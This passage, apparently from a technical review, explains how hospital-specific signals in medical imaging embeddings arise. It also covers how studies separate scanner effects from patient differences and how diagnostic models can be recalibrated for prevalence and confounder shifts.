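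Steiner and colleagues found similar losses with five foundation models. When they compared patients only within the same tissue source site, the AUROC fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69 for the number of mutations in a tumor and from 0.65–0.70 to 0.55–0.60 for age. Each site code covers one cancer type, so part of these losses comes from removing differences between cancer types.

Dehkharghanian and colleagues controlled for cancer type by predicting the acquisition site separately within each of 30 cancer types. Features from KimiaNet, the network trained to recognize TCGA cancers, still predicted the site more accurately than features from the same network trained on everyday photographs. They were more accurate in every cancer type, by an average of 14 percentage points. Training on cancer labels therefore seems to have strengthened the site signature beyond what recognizing the organ would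 explain.

The signature also affected their image search. Ten of 40 prostate cancer slides came from the University of Pittsburgh. When the team searched for the five slides most similar to each of these ten, 43 of the 50 results came from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Dehkharghanian and colleagues list patient demographics as well as scanners and stains among the likely causes, but their experiments do not separate the effects of these causes.

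### Patient differences within one health system

Site signatures may not be entirely technical, because classifiers can predict patient characteristics from embeddings even when every slide went through the same laboratory. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on embeddings from a frozen pathology encoder, using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of New York's Mount Sinai Health System, which stains and scans its routine slides centrally. Averaged over the organs tested, the classifiers predicted sex best, with an AUROC of 0.828. The AUROC for age group was 0.733, and self-reported race was the hardest to predict, at 0.662.

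Different diagnoses explain only a little of this. The researchers grouped cases with similar diagnosis texts and measured the AUROC within each group, which lowered the averages by 0.01 to 0.02. The AUROC for race in breast tissue fell from 0.750 to 0.743. That is far above the 0.507 for ancestry in TCGA breast cancers under preserved-site cross-validation, but the two results are compatible. The Mount Sinai classifiers trained on many more patients and on benign tissue as well as cancer, and they predicted self-reported race, not genetic ancestry.

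The signal may come from technical differences or medical practice rather than biology. Central staining doesn't standardize how tissue was fixed beforehand, and the team tested on new patients but not on data from a separate hospital. In skin, where the AUROC for race was highest at 0.793, Chen and colleagues suggest pigmentation and differences in who gets a biopsy as possible explanations. For example, doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups, so the samples may contain different mixes of disease.

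### Study designs that separate the effects

Each of the main designs holds something constant between hospitals and leaves other differences uncontrolled.

| Design | What stays constant | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Matched acquisition | Patient and tissue | Technical steps that the laboratory did not repeat |
| Traveling subjects | Person | Changes between visits, unrepresentative volunteers |
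| Balanced sampling | Mix of recorded classes or groups | Unrecorded differences |
| Covariates in the model | Recorded characteristics, by calculation | Unrecorded differences, a wrong formula |

Rescanned slides isolate the scanner most cleanly, but cannot show how much hospitals' patients differ. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, estimated both effects by combining two datasets. In one, nine healthy men traveled to 12 sites for brain scans. In the other, each of nine sites had scanned its own patients and healthy volunteers, 805 people in all. The team fitted both together with a model of the form

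connectivity = average + scanner effect + sampling effect + disorder + person + noise.

Scans of the traveling men are used to estimate the scanner effect. Once the model accounts for it, the remaining differences between healthy volunteers at different sites are the sampling effect. Across brain connections, the scanner effect had a standard deviation of 0.041, and the sampling effect in healthy people had one of 0.027. The effects of schizophrenia, depression and autism ranged from 0.030 to 0.038, so both kinds of site difference were large enough to matter in a study of these disorders.

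All the autism patients came from one site, so Yamashita and colleagues could not separate the effect of autism from anything else unusual about that site's patients. Scans of the traveling men could not solve this empty-cell problem because none of the men had autism. The men were also all between 24 and 32, and a scanner might affect images of older people differently.

Most studies have no traveling subjects and adjust for covariates instead, usually with a regression on age, sex and site. This works if the hospitals' patients overlap in age and sex. If one hospital scans only teenagers and another only pensioners, the regression has to extend each hospital's age trend to ages that hospital never scanned. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*. A version of ComBat with covariates removed the batch effect at any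 level of overlap when age had a linear effect, but when the effect was curved and overlap was poor, the batches could remain as different as before the correction.

Their alternative first discards people who have no counterpart in the other dataset, then matches the rest on sex, continent and age. They applied it to 27 brain imaging datasets, which form 351 pairs. For 242 pairs, matching left fewer than 30 people, and the method produced no estimate because doing so would have required strong assumptions. It found a significant difference in 66% of the remaining pairs. Matching on three characteristics leaves unrecorded differences in place, so even these significant results might not be purely technical.

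### Has the scanner changed, or the patients?

A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model has to know whether its data differ from the training data for technical reasons or because its patients are different. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. For a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy, the disease Y affects the patient's anatomy Z, which the scanner records as the image X. Moving to a new hospital can change any of these steps. In the table, P(X | Z) is the distribution of images for a given anatomy.

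| Type of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Older patients |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | More patients with the disease |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y) | The disease affects the anatomy differently |
| Annotation | P(Y given X) | Different grading rules |
| Acquisition | P(X given Z) | A new scanner |

Population and annotation shift apply to labels that people derive from the image, such as a tumor outline, while prevalence and manifestation shift apply to labels that exist independently of the image, such as a biopsy result. It can be hard to tell which type of shift explains a difference between real datasets. In the chest X-ray datasets that Compton and colleagues combined, 26.0% of CheXpert images and 1.2% of PadChest images are labeled with edema (fluid in the lungs). The CheXpert patients may have been sicker, or the two datasets may have used the label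 differently.

Referral also affects which cases enter a dataset. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. If selection depends on both the image and the disease, it can create a link between the two that does not exist in the wider population.

A pure change in prevalence has a simple remedy:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

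Suppose a model trained where 20% of patients have a disease gives a patient a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5. At a hospital where only 5% have the disease, the prevalence odds are 0.053 instead of 0.25. Scaling the patient's odds by the same ratio gives 0.32, a probability of 24%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that this kind of recalibration requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no labeled images from the new hospital.

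The same correction does harm if the scanner is the real cause. In the earlier example of a mutation present in half of all tumors, a new scanner lowered every log-odds value by 1.5, and sensitivity fell from 84% to 60%. The average score fell by as much as it would have if the mutation's prevalence had dropped to 12.5%. A laboratory that mistook the shift for such a drop and adjusted for it would lower every score again, and sensitivity would fall to 23%. Conversely, Castro and colleagues warn that methods for making images from different hospitals look alike can fail or do damage when the prevalence has changed.

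*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method to tell these cases apart without labels. The method compares new images with a reference set, using the diagnostic model's outputs and the embeddings from a self-supervised encoder. If either differs, it estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference set to match. If the embeddings then agree, it attributes the change to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence changed too.

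The embeddings are essential because a new scanner may barely affect the outputs. With 250 mammography examinations, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests using trained encoders detected at least 80%. An encoder's site signature therefore has a practical use in detecting scanner changes. The method can distinguish a change in prevalence from other shifts, but it groups a new scanner with a new mix of men and women because both change the images. A hospital would still have to check its patient records and equipment logs to learn which of the two had changed.

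### Should a model ignore the hospital?

The case for removing site information is strongest when the hospital is a proxy for something the model should not use. Howard and colleagues note that women of African ancestry with breast cancer have worse outcomes, which stage and tumor subtype do not fully explain, and that delayed or inadequate treatment may contribute. A model that infers patients' likely ancestry from their hospital's stain could learn to predict poor outcomes that better care would have prevented. The link between stain and outcome could also disappear when the hospital replaces its scanner.

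Removing site signatures can also erase real differences between patient populations, as centering does when hospitals have different shares of tumors. Suppose 40% of patients at a referral hospital and 10% at a screening clinic have a disease, and the signs in a patient's tissue double the odds. The correct probability is then 57% at the referral hospital and 18% at the clinic. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from both, but unable to tell the sites apart, would give 40% in each case. With a cutoff of 50%, it would not flag the referral patient. But a model that can identify the site gives lower estimates at the clinic, even for patients who have the disease, and can miss them as a result. This happened to the NIH patients with pneumonia in the chest X-ray example.

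*No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes a related argument about patient groups. If a disease looks different in two groups for biological reasons, a model may need information about group membership and may never be equally accurate in both. Forcing equal treatment of the images could then harm one group without helping the other. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) concludes that every method for reducing bias depends on assumptions about what caused the differences in the data, including ethical judgments about which differences a model may use; image data cannot settle those judgments.

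Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, keep the confounder and adjust for its new frequency. They train a model to predict the disease y and the confounder z together, then reweight its output for each image x:

p_new(y, z | x) ∝ p_old(y, z | x) × p_new(y, z) / p_old(y, z).

Adding up the results over z gives the probability of disease. In the hospital example, half the X-rays are portable and half are fixed, and 40% of portable images and 10% of fixed ones show fluid around the lungs. The hospital then starts using portable machines for routine checks, and the share of portable images with fluid falls to 10%. Portable images with fluid drop from 20% of all images to 5%, while those without fluid rise from 30% to 45%. A portable image that the model gave a 60% probability of fluid now gets weights of 0.6 × 5/20 = 0.15 for fluid and 0.4 × 45/30 = 0.60 for no fluid. Dividing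 0.15 by the total of 0.75 gives a new probability of 20%. Adjusting only for the fall in overall prevalence, from 25% to 10%, would give 33%.

The method can estimate the new frequencies from unlabeled images. It starts with the old frequencies, calculates adjusted probabilities for every new image and averages them to get better frequencies, repeating this until the frequencies stop changing. Sun and colleagues tested it on CheXpert while varying the correlation between disease and confounder. An unadjusted model got steadily worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, while models trained to ignore the confounder performed about the same throughout. The adjusted model beat the models trained to ignore the confounder when the correlation was strong in either direction, because the confounder then carried useful information about the disease.

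The method needs the confounder's labels during training and well-calibrated probabilities. It divides by the old frequency of each combination of disease and confounder, so it cannot work if one hospital supplied all the tumors and the other all the normal tissue. Above all, it assumes that images with the same disease and confounder look alike before and after the change. A new scanner breaks that assumption, so the hospital would have to correct for the scanner first, preferably with matched scans of its own patients' tissue.
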